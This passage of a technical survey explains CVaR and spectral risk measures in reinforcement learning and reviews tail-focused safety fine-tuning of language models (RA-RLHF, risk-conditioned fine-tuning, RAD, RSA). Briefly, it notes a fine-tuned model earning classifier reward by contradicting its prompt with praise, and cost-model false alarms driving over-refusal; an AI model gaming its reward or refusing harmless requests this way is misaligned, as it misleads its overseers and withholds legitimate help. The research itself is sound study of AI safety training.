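where C is the cost and t is a threshold. If t rises slightly, the first term grows by the same amount, and the second shrinks by that amount times P(C > t)/α. The sum therefore falls for as long as more than a fraction α of costs are above t, and rises once fewer than α are. The minimum is at the VaR. There, the second term equals the average amount by which tail costs exceed t, and adding t gives their average. For the ten costs at α = 0.2, the expression equals 15 at t = 3, 14 anywhere from t = 5 to t = 8, and 15 again at t = 10.

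For a fixed t, the expression is an ordinary expectation, so standard training can reduce it. The algorithm can treat t as one more parameter. If 30% of a batch is above t and α is 0.2, the gradient with respect to t is 1 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.5, so training raises t. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) estimates CVaR with a procedure based on this form and limits it while optimising the expected total, whereas the Lagrangian methods described earlier limit the mean cost. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict t from the prompt and the risk level.

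RePO (Peng and colleagues) uses the same excess term but fixes the threshold t at zero, whereas CVaR sets t so that a share α of outcomes lies beyond it.

### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure sorts the outcomes and takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to one and never decrease as outcomes get worse. For ten outcomes, the mean gives each a weight of 0.1, while CVaR at α = 0.2 gives the worst two 0.5 each and the other eight zero. VaR is not a spectral risk measure, because it puts all its weight on one outcome and none on worse ones.

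Half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.2 gives the worst two costs a weight of 0.3 each and the other eight 0.05 each. The result is 9, halfway between the mean of 4 and the CVaR of 14. Any sum (1 − w) · mean + w · CVaR is a spectral measure, and *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses the general result that every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different risk levels.

Replacing the maximum with CVaR makes a mixture less abrupt. At α = 0.05, policy A from the first section has a CVaR of 10 and policy B has a CVaR of 1. A scores better than B on the mixture until w reaches about 0.05, compared with 0.01 when the second term was the maximum. Policy C, which was not optimal for any weighted sum of mean and maximum, has a CVaR of 14. Both its CVaR and its mean are worse than A's, so C is not Pareto optimal for mean and CVaR.

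### The CVaR policy gradient

An ordinary policy gradient runs a batch of episodes, which are complete attempts at a task. It then changes the policy so that actions from cheap episodes become more probable and actions from expensive ones less so. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent for CVaR. From N episodes, the algorithm takes the worst αN, sets v to the VaR of the batch, and computes

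(1/(αN)) · Σ (Cᵢ − v) · ∇ log π(episode i),

summing over the tail only. The last factor is the direction that makes the agent's actions in episode i more probable. Training moves the opposite way, most strongly for the episodes that exceed v by the most.

The number subtracted from each cost must be the VaR here, whereas in the ordinary method it can be any constant because it affects only the noise. Changing the policy also changes which episodes make up the tail, and subtracting the VaR accounts for this. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary formula to the worst episodes without subtracting the VaR can produce an arbitrarily large error. The VaR estimated from a batch of N episodes is slightly off, but the resulting bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

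They tested the method on Tetris, where clearing one line scored 1 point and clearing four at once scored 16. At α = 0.05, with 1,000 games per batch, the CVaR policy had a lower average score than an ordinary policy gradient but did better in its worst games. It avoided building deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points when a long piece fills them but raise the stack in the meantime.

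### Few useful samples, and blindness to success

The gradient uses only a small fraction of each batch. With 64 episodes and α = 0.05, the tail is 3.2 episodes, which the algorithm rounds up to four. The mildest of the four has a cost of exactly v, so its weight is zero and only the other three affect the update. A developer would need about twenty times as much data to get as many useful episodes as ordinary training.

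*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identified a second problem, called blindness to success. Good episodes fall outside the tail, so the learner never finds out what went right in them. If every episode in the tail has the same outcome, Cᵢ − v is zero for all of them and learning stops.

In one example, an agent in a small maze earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points. The expected penalty is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the best average score. A longer path around the guard has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

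With 400 episodes per batch, the agent trained with the CVaR gradient quickly learned to avoid the guard. By about the fifteenth batch, it was reaching the target by the long path in up to half of the episodes, through the randomness in its actions. Training used only the worst 20 episodes in each batch, and these never included the ones that reached the target. Most of the 20 were episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching the target or the guard, which all scored exactly −32. With no differences in the tail to learn from, the agent ended up never reaching the target.

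Greenberg and colleagues also bound the chance of escape. If the worst fraction β of episodes share one outcome, and β is larger than α, the probability of getting out within n updates is at most

n · exp( −2N(β − α)² ).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400, the probability of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because their tails are more likely to consist entirely of the shared outcome.

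### Gradual caution and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies in a method called CeSoR. The first is a risk schedule, which starts training at α = 1, the plain average, and lowers α linearly to its target over the first 80% of updates. For a target of 0.05 and 250 updates, α is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200. Early updates therefore use successful episodes as well as failures. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same schedule to text generation.

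The second remedy samples hard conditions more often. In the maze, the developer controls how likely the guard is to appear and how high the fee tends to be. After each batch, the algorithm refits these settings to the conditions in which the agent scored worst, so later batches contain more guards and higher fees. A fifth of episodes always use the original settings, in case the agent's weak points change.

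To correct for the altered sampling, each episode gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one. If the sampler raised the chance of a guard from 20% to 80%, episodes with a guard would have a weight of 0.25 and the others a weight of 4. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most a fraction α of its usual value, enough to make up for how few episodes normally fall in the tail. In practice the sampler only approximates sampling from the tail.

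These are the scores in the maze, where higher is better and CVaR is the average of the lowest 5% of scores:

| Training | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR gave up 2 points of average score and gained 56 points in the tail compared with average-only training. Neither remedy worked alone. With only the schedule, the agent learned the short path while α was high, and by the time α was low it had stopped trying the long one. With only the harder conditions, it remained blind to its successes. The two together let it see good strategies and judge them under bad conditions. (Exact weights would leave the expected gradient unchanged, so the sampler's contribution probably comes from less noisy estimates, and perhaps from a limit of 5 that the researchers put on the weights.)

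The other two experiments used α = 0.01. In a driving game, the agent had to stay close behind a car that occasionally braked hard. CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the other methods and avoided the rare collisions that occurred under average-only training. The plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than average-only training, even though it optimised CVaR.

In the third task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, which surged in about one of every 72 episodes. The agent trained only on the average kept four servers by default and added more during a surge, while the one trained with the CVaR gradient kept eight at all times. The CeSoR agent kept five and added more when needed. Compared with average-only training, CeSoR had a 44% lower CVaR cost and a 7% higher average cost. Compared with the CVaR gradient, its CVaR cost was 17% lower and its average cost was 33% lower.

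CeSoR requires control over training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Return Capping* that, under CeSoR's schedule, training can get stuck at the best policy for the average if it is very different from the best policy for the tail. In one of their test tasks, an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time has the highest expected result, about 268 tokens, but loses everything 74% of the time. A policy that does well in its worst runs has to bet much less from the start.

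### Using every episode

Return Capping keeps all the episodes but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. The agent can still learn from successful episodes because they score higher than failures, but it gains nothing from exceeding the cap. In terms of costs, this means minimising E[max(C, t)], which equals t + E[max(0, C − t)]. For any given t, this selects the same policy as the Rockafellar–Uryasev form. Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, the best policy under the cap is also the best for CVaR.

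Nobody knows that value in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap a little towards the VaR of each new batch. Early in training, this could put the cap at the score of a failed episode and hide every difference between episodes. To prevent this, the developer sets a minimum cap slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. Mead and colleagues found that Return Capping outperformed the CVaR gradient methods they compared it with on several tasks.

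Luo and Delage use a different method to learn more from each batch. CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α, so they write the objective as a weighted sum of CVaR and that average. Because the two terms are equal, the weight between them affects only how the algorithm estimates the gradient, not what the agent should learn. The VaR of the total return from one state follows from the VaRs at the next states, so the algorithm can learn from every step of every episode, including episodes with high returns.

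They compared the methods on three simulated tasks, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per batch. In a maze with α = 0.1, the tail of each batch was two episodes, and the CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return Capping scored well on average but did not settle on the safe path in every run, even with the correct cap. The combined method quickly settled on that path in every run. In a version of Lunar Lander where landing on the right added a large random bonus or penalty, only the combined method ended up landing on the left nearly every time.

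Luo and Delage altered the tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain on other tasks. They also have no proof that the VaR part converges by itself. A developer can reduce that part's weight to zero during training, which leaves the plain CVaR gradient and its guarantees.

### Mixing the mean with CVaR

Blindness to success is a reason to keep an average-case term even if only the tail matters. Moghimi and Ku tested this with distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates many quantiles of its future return instead of just the mean. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, can optimise any spectral measure. It computes the thresholds from the estimated quantiles at the start of the task, finds the best policy for those thresholds, and repeats. In theory, no round makes the objective worse, though the algorithm may not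 reach the best policy.

The table gives average returns, so higher is better, for three objectives on a simulated trading task and a windy version of Lunar Lander.

| Task | Trained on | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Mean | 1.43 | −1.36 |
| Trading | Half mean, half CVaR | 1.11 | −0.68 |
| Trading | CVaR | 0.56 | −0.21 |
| Lunar Lander | Mean | 27.36 | −8.07 |
| Lunar Lander | Half mean, half CVaR | 31.70 | −2.85 |
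| Lunar Lander | CVaR | 22.28 | −13.51 |

On the trading task, the mixture was a fairly good compromise. Compared with training on the mean, it improved CVaR 59% as much as pure CVaR training did and reduced average return 37% as much.

On Lunar Lander, the mixture had the best result on both measures, and training on CVaR gave a worse CVaR than training on the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this largely to blindness to success. However, the standard deviations between training runs were 11 to 21 points, larger than most of the differences in the table, so the ranking could easily change with more runs. The maze results of Greenberg and colleagues are stronger evidence that training on the tail alone can fail even when judged by CVaR.

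### Plans that change midway

All the methods above apply CVaR to the total over a whole episode, which researchers call static CVaR. Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan at the start may no longer look best partway through.

Suppose a task has two stages and the developer wants the lowest CVaR at α = 0.75. Half the time, the first stage goes badly and the task ends with a loss of 10. Otherwise the first stage adds no loss, and the agent chooses between a safe finish with a loss of 4 and a gamble with an equal chance of losing 5 or 0. Measured from the start, the worst 75% of outcomes are the bad half plus the worse half of what follows a good first stage. The safe plan has a CVaR of (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75, which is 8, and the gamble has a CVaR of 8.33, so the agent should plan to choose the safe finish.

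Suppose the first stage has gone well. If the agent recalculates CVaR at 0.75 for the remaining stage, the safe finish has a CVaR of 4 and the gamble has a CVaR of (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 0)/0.75, or 3.33. The agent therefore switches to the gamble, although nothing unexpected has happened.

To stick to the original plan, the agent has to change its risk level along the way. After a good first stage, only half of the remaining outcomes belong to the original tail, so the right level is 0.5. At that level the gamble scores 5 and the safe finish scores higher. Moghimi and Ku show how to compute these levels for any spectral measure. In their worked example, a level of 0.4 becomes 0.5 in one intermediate state and 0.25 in another, and the weights of a mixture also change. They use the calculation only to explain a finished policy. Earlier researchers had built training algorithms on it, but Hau and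 others showed in 2023 that it is unreliable for training.

The best policy for static CVaR therefore generally depends on the history as well as the current state. The usual solution is to give the agent its running total as an extra input, so it can tell how close it is to the threshold t. Tamar et al. and Luo and Delage left out this input for simplicity and still obtained cautious policies.

Dynamic CVaR keeps plans consistent over time by applying the measure again at every step, working backwards from the end. Ordinary step-by-step algorithms can find these plans, but the resulting objective is hard to interpret and can be far too cautious. If a task has ten steps with independent costs and α is 0.1, dynamic CVaR scores a fixed plan as if every step fell in its own worst tenth, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

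Some distributional methods pick the action with the best CVaR at the same fixed α in every state, which optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. On the trading task at α = 0.5, Moghimi and Ku measured a CVaR of 0.14 for this approach and 0.27 for QR-SRM. At α = 0.2, the CVaRs were similar (−0.17 for the fixed-α approach and −0.21 for QR-SRM), but the fixed-α approach had a lower average return (0.40 against 0.56).

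## Training language models on the tail of harmful outcomes

In the previous section's tasks, each run of the agent gives one cost. A chatbot answers many prompts and could answer each in many ways, so a developer who wants to average its worst outcomes must first decide what counts as an outcome. The definition differs across the four studies in this section. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.

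### Risk-Averse RLHF

RA-RLHF, a method from Chaudhary and colleagues, differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in which responses it trains on. In each iteration, it draws a batch of B prompts, generates one response to each and scores the responses with a fixed reward model. It then updates the policy on only the B₀ lowest-scoring responses.

The number of responses kept from each batch falls gradually from B to αB, on a schedule like CeSoR's. With a batch size B of 100, α = 0.4, and a decline from iteration 30 to iteration 95, the policy learns from 100 responses at iteration 30, 73 at iteration 60, and 40 from iteration 95 onwards. The researchers also start from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that early batches contain some successes.

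The update only approximates the CVaR gradient. It maximises the ordinary RLHF objective over the remaining responses, whereas the exact formula also subtracts the value at risk.

The first experiment trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue the opening of a film review so that the result sounded positive. Two others trained it to continue comments from the Jigsaw dataset and text from RealToxicityPrompts, respectively, without being toxic. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

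| Task | GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

On both toxicity tasks, the gain over RLHF is several times the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is larger but much less certain. Perplexity on that task rose from 44.3 to 47.4, so the model became slightly worse at predicting a fixed set of positive reviews.

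Focusing training more on the tail also raised the average reward. When α was lowered from 0.4 to 0.2, the average over all 5,000 test reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Negative prompts probably had the most room for improvement, so concentrating on them raised the average.

Higher scores did not always mean better text. One test prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic" and scored 0.69, while the RLHF model scored −1.50. A sentiment classifier rewards the switch to praise, though a reader would find the contradiction strange.

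Chaudhary and colleagues also ran the film-review task on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The score on the hardest prompts rose from −1.51 with RLHF to −1.11 with RA-RLHF, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. They did a single run, which covered 70% of the training data before reaching the server's time limit, and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model to save memory. The result suggests that the method can work on a larger model, but one run does not show how much the result would vary.

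In the film-review results, "tail" refers to the difficult prompts. The test used only prompts that themselves scored −2.5 or lower, and the reported figures are the average scores of the continuations. They don't measure how bad the worst responses to those prompts were.

### Tails over prompts and tails over responses

Because RA-RLHF uses only one response per prompt, it can't distinguish a hard prompt from an easy one that happened to get a bad response. Liu and colleagues, in a September 2026 paper on risk-conditioned fine-tuning, take the tail separately for each prompt. They generate many responses to each prompt, average over the worst fraction α of them, then average the results over prompts.

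The two definitions can favour different policies. Suppose two prompts are equally common and a model gives ten responses to each. All ten responses to the hard prompt have a harm score of 5. Nine responses to the ordinary prompt score 0 and one scores 4. The developer could either remove the one bad response to the ordinary prompt or lower the score of every response to the hard prompt to 3. With α at 0.1, the tail is either the worst two of all 20 responses or the worst one for each prompt. Under the first definition, the average score in the tail is lower if the developer improves the responses to the hard prompt (3.5 rather than 5). Under the second, it is lower if the developer removes the bad response (2.5 rather than 3.5).

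| Policy | Worst 2 of all 20 | Worst 1 for each prompt, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary prompt fixed | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard prompt improved | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Fixing the ordinary prompt does not improve the pooled tail, because the two worst responses still come from the hard prompt, but it improves the per-prompt tail more than the other change does.

A pooled tail focuses training on prompts that regularly produce bad responses, and it can leave out an occasional bad response to any other prompt. A per-prompt tail includes these occasional responses but is averaged over prompts, so a prompt sent by only one user in 10,000 gets a weight of one ten-thousandth, however harmful the responses are. Adversarial training of image classifiers similarly takes the worst case for each image and averages over images.

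A developer worried about both problems could sample many responses to each prompt, compute the average harm of the worst responses to each, and average those values over only the worst prompts. None of the four studies trains a model this way. The method would need many responses to each of many prompts, and most of those responses would have no effect on the update.

Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF as using a per-prompt tail, but the algorithm Chaudhary and colleagues published sorts one batch of responses to different prompts. This difference matters when comparing the two methods.

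### One policy for many risk levels

RA-RLHF needs a separate training run for each risk level α. Liu and colleagues instead train one policy that takes α as an input, so a developer can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

Each update uses eight prompts with randomly chosen risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and 32 responses to each prompt. A small network predicts the threshold t below which a response belongs to the tail. If G is a response's reward after the KL penalty, the response scores

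t − max(0, t − G)/α.

With t at 5 and α at 0.2, responses with rewards of 5 and 8 both score 5, while a response with a reward of 3 scores −5. As in Return Capping, raising the reward above the threshold doesn't increase the score.

The researchers compared three ways of giving the model its risk level, α. The simplest puts an instruction such as "Risk control alpha: 0.2" and a short explanation before the prompt. The other two leave the model's original weights fixed and add a blend of five small sets of weight changes to either the output layer or the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A small network uses α to set the proportions of the blend. Both methods worked better than the text instruction, and changing the attention layers worked slightly better than changing the output layer. On Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, the attention version increased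 the number of parameters by about 1% and training time by 8%.

A developer could avoid this extra machinery by training one cautious and one permissive policy and averaging their logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities. But this works badly when the best response at an intermediate risk level is one that neither policy is likely to give. Suppose the cautious policy refuses 98% of the time and the permissive one answers in full 98% of the time, while each gives a careful partial answer 1% of the time and the other policy's usual response 1% of the time. Averaging their logits equally gives the partial answer a probability of only about 5%. On harmful requests at α = 0.2, a version of this method scored 7.20, compared with 8.54 for the risk-conditioned policy.

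The table shows how Pythia-70M did at two risk levels that the conditioned policy had not seen in training. The fixed policies used RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 or α = 0.9. Higher scores are better in every row, and the score for harmful requests is the negated output of a cost model.

| Task | Evaluation level | Fixed, α = 0.1 | Fixed, α = 0.9 | Risk-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.2 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
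| Harmful requests | 0.8 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Film reviews | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.2 | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.8 | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

On film reviews, the cautious policy did better in the worst fifth and worse over the worst four fifths. This is the expected trade-off, although the second difference is well within the variation between runs. On the other two tasks, training at 0.1 gave the higher score even at the evaluation level of 0.8, so concentrating on the tail did not hurt broader performance, at least as the classifiers measured it.

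The input could also be used to control the score. When the score was always measured on the worst fifth of responses to harmful requests, raising the input from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered it from 8.55 to 6.12. A few neighbouring settings were out of order, but the overall trend was smooth.

RA-RLHF policies trained separately for each evaluation level scored almost the same as the conditioned policy, with 8.58 against 8.54 on harmful requests at level 0.2. Liu and colleagues also trained separate policies with their own update rule, and these beat RA-RLHF in most cases. The researchers attribute the advantage to how they optimise CVaR. Some of it could come from the evaluation, which measured the tail for each prompt separately, whereas RA-RLHF had trained on a tail pooled across prompts.

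The scores on harmful requests are less informative about helpfulness because the reward for that task was the negated cost alone. A policy that refused everything could score well if it stayed close enough to the reference model. The independent judge, the language model Gemma-4-31B, also rated only safety. It chose the separately trained RA-RLHF policies over the conditioned one in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on harmful requests, and never chose the original model.

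The scores also hardly changed with model size. At α = 0.2, Pythia-70M went from −2.83 to 8.54, Pythia-2.8B from −2.78 to 8.61, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from −2.70 to 8.68. Llama's developer had already given it safety training, so it is odd that it started at nearly the same score as a tiny model with none. The cost model's scores may depend more on the wording of a refusal, which even a tiny model can learn, than on how harmful a response is.

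### Comparing whole cost distributions

CVaR requires the developer to choose a risk level before training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a condition that doesn't, called first-order stochastic dominance. When each model's costs are sorted, the new model's cost must be no higher than a reference model's at any quantile, or position in the ranking. If this holds, the new model is at least as good by the mean, by CVaR at every level, and by every other spectral risk measure.

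The condition is hard to impose exactly because two cost distributions often cross, so RAD uses a softer version. At each quantile, it measures how much the cost falls from the reference model to the new one, counting any increase as zero. The weighted average of these reductions must be at least κ, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit while the policy learns to be helpful. RAD pools the costs from all prompts and responses, so any tail is a tail of the pooled distribution.

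An example with five equally weighted quantiles shows a gap in the constraint.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's cost | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| New model's cost | −10 | −8 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Reduction that counts | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reduction is 4, so the new model meets a limit of κ = 4 even though its highest cost has risen from 8 to 20. It would have failed a constraint requiring the mean cost to fall by 4, because the mean fell by only 1.6. RAD's constraint ignores the increase, so it is weaker here than a limit on expected cost.

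The actual fall in any spectral measure equals the weighted reductions minus the weighted increases. RAD therefore guarantees a fall of κ only if the increases, which Chittepu and colleagues call reverse violations, are zero. They state this condition and report that the increases usually approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not push them toward zero.

Putting all the weight on the tail helps, but a model can still pass without lowering its CVaR. With equal weight on the two highest quantiles, the new model in the table would fail, because neither of those costs went down. But if the two costs changed from 6 and 8 to −2 and 16, the average counted reduction would be 4 and the model would pass, although its CVaR would still be 7.

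Training needs a gradient, so the researchers smooth the constraint with a technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. Each response then earns credit for every improved quantile whose cost is at or above its own. In the table, before smoothing, the response with a cost of −10 earns credit for two quantiles, the one with −8 for one, and the other three for none. Costs of 4 and 20 therefore produce the same safety signal. Smoothing blurs the boundaries between these levels of credit.

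Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. They gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10 because the reference model's mean cost was about zero. The table covers seven ways of weighting the quantiles. The linear, power, exponential and Wang weightings spread the weight over most of the distribution but put more of it on the worse outcomes. A positive number in the third column means a lower average cost than Safe RLHF's.

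| Weighting | Safe responses | Advantage in mean cost | HarmBench wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| VaR | 0.88 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 0.97 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 0.94 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Power | 0.96 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 0.96 | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
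| Wang | 0.96 | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference model. Five of the weightings did better than Safe RLHF, with CVaR highest at 97%, but the uniform and VaR weightings did worse. The same trained cost model guided training and classified the responses as safe or unsafe, so these percentages can't show its errors.

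The CVaR version lowered the cost of the worst outcomes but had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF. The difference is modest compared with the total improvement, since Safe RLHF beat the reference model by 138.5 on the scale used in the third column. The trained reward model also rated the CVaR version's responses less helpful than Safe RLHF's in more than half of comparisons. The exponential and Wang weightings roughly matched Safe RLHF on mean cost and helpfulness, and produced nearly as many safe responses as CVaR. As with the trading agent in the previous section, putting some weight on ordinary outcomes gave a better compromise than using the tail alone, though the ranking of the weightings is uncertain with three training runs.

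The last column comes from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial harmful prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version won 28.6% of the comparisons, lost 24.9%, and tied the rest. That 3.7-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure across the three runs. The power and exponential weightings had clearer leads, of 9.7 and 8.1 points. All these comparisons measure only how often one response is less harmful than another, so avoiding a dangerous answer counts no more than making a slight improvement.

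### Risk at every token

RSA, introduced in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, December 2025), measures risk at every token, whereas the earlier methods all measure it over finished responses. It extends SACPO, which trains a model first to be helpful and then to be safe. Both steps can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model.

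RSA adds a term to the DPO loss. In the safety step, this term compares the new model with the helpful one at each position in a response. For every possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Their ordinary average would be a KL divergence, but RSA instead applies a risk measure, either CVaR or the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to worse values. Applying the measure at every position makes it a dynamic risk measure, with the consistency over time and the extra caution described earlier.

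The training loss applies the risk measure to how far the model has drifted from its helpful version, not to a score for harm. Zhang and colleagues derive the loss from a limit on risk-adjusted cost, and they argue that drift is itself dangerous because it can damage abilities the model already had. But information about harm enters the loss only through the annotators' choice of the safer response in each pair, so a rare and catastrophic kind of response that appears in none of the pairs has no direct effect on the loss.

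The researchers also avoid adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. In a practical variant, they train a second model with a fixed and deliberately large penalty on harm, then average its parameters with those of the helpful model. A developer can adjust the balance between the two objectives without further training by changing the proportions of the average.

In the first experiment, they trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts likely to provoke harmful responses. RSA had a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF or SACPO, and its safety scores varied less within most types of harm. The lower variation is encouraging, but the 83 prompts were split among several types of harm, so each measure of variation is based on only a few prompts.

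The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 conversations in 27 risky settings. The results below are for conversations with injection attacks. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of safe conversations that it did not flag. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe.

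| Training | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |

The CVaR version identified almost as many unsafe cases as SACPO and wrongly flagged 51% of safe cases, compared with SACPO's 77%. The entropic version found the most unsafe cases. These results concern how well a model recognises danger. A model that does this well can still occasionally write a harmful response, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm such a response would do.

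### Rare and severe responses

The risk levels in these experiments are too high to give much influence to the very rare, very harmful responses that researchers often cite to justify tail training. CVaR at level α averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it weights an outcome at most 1/α times as heavily as the mean does, or ten times at α = 0.1 and five times at α = 0.2. Suppose a tenth of a model's responses have a cost of 1, and one response in 100,000 has a cost of 1,000. In CVaR at 0.1, the mild responses contribute about 1 and the severe one contributes 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, so the mild responses outweigh it by ten to one, as they do in the mean.

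Lowering α would shift the balance but soon leave too few samples. With 32 responses to a prompt, a risk level of 0.001 corresponds to a thirtieth of a response. At the reported settings, training the risk-conditioned policy uses 10,000 × 8 × 32, or about 2.6 million, responses, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear two or three times in the whole run. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short at risk levels between those it trained on. The main constant in that limit is inversely proportional to the lowest α, so lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the limit a hundred times looser.

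The evaluations can also miss rare failures. Liu and colleagues tested each prompt with 64 responses. If one response in 1,000 to a prompt is dangerous, 64 samples will miss it 94% of the time. Responses beyond the first few dozen can matter a great deal, since Angell and colleagues found that repeated sampling drew harmful answers to far more requests than a single try did. The RSA experiment, with 83 prompts, has a similar limit. With one response per prompt, a model that fails on 1% of such prompts would have a 43% chance of passing all 83.

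Errors in the cost model also matter more in the tail than in the mean. Selecting the responses with the highest predicted costs picks out harmful responses along with harmless ones that the model has misjudged. If 1,000 responses include ten harmful ones and 50 harmless ones with equally high scores, five sixths of the highest-scoring 6% are false alarms. Training then mostly penalizes harmless answers, which can lead to over-refusal. Pandit and colleagues found many false alarms in Safe RLHF's cost model, which suggests that this is a realistic problem.

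Even a cost model that ranks every response correctly may not capture severity. If it learns from comparisons, the gap between two scores reflects how confident people would be that one response is more harmful, rather than how much more harmful it is. People would agree almost unanimously that a working recipe for a nerve agent is worse than an insult, and just as unanimously that the insult is worse than a polite refusal. A tail average over these scores may therefore treat the two differences as similar, even if the first difference in harm is a thousand times larger.

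The experiments show only that training small models on the worst 10% to 40% of outcomes improved classifier scores for fairly common failures, sometimes without lowering the average. Liu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people score a set of responses to each prompt and the researchers average the worst scores. This test would not depend on a cost model, but with a few dozen responses per prompt, it would still miss most failures much rarer than one in a hundred.

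## Distributionally robust reinforcement learning

Training on a tail gives more weight to the bad outcomes seen during training, but offers little protection if conditions change afterwards, such as when a robot carries a heavier load or a chatbot's users send different prompts. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for such changes by training on the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that the developer considers possible. The size of the set controls the balance between the average case and the worst case. The objective is the mean loss if the set contains only the training distribution, and the maximum loss if it contains every distribution over the training examples.

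### The KL ambiguity set

A common ambiguity set contains every distribution q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution p is at most r, the radius. If example i has loss ℓᵢ, the worst-case expected loss is the largest value of

Σ qᵢ·ℓᵢ subject to Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ r.

Searching through all these distributions at every training step would be slow, but the problem has an equivalent form, the dual, with a single unknown. To derive it, put a price τ on the divergence, as with a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

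Σ qᵢ·ℓᵢ − τ·( Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − r ).

Setting the derivative for each qᵢ to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, shows that the worst distribution gives each example a probability proportional to

pᵢ · exp(ℓᵢ/τ).

Substituting these probabilities back in gives

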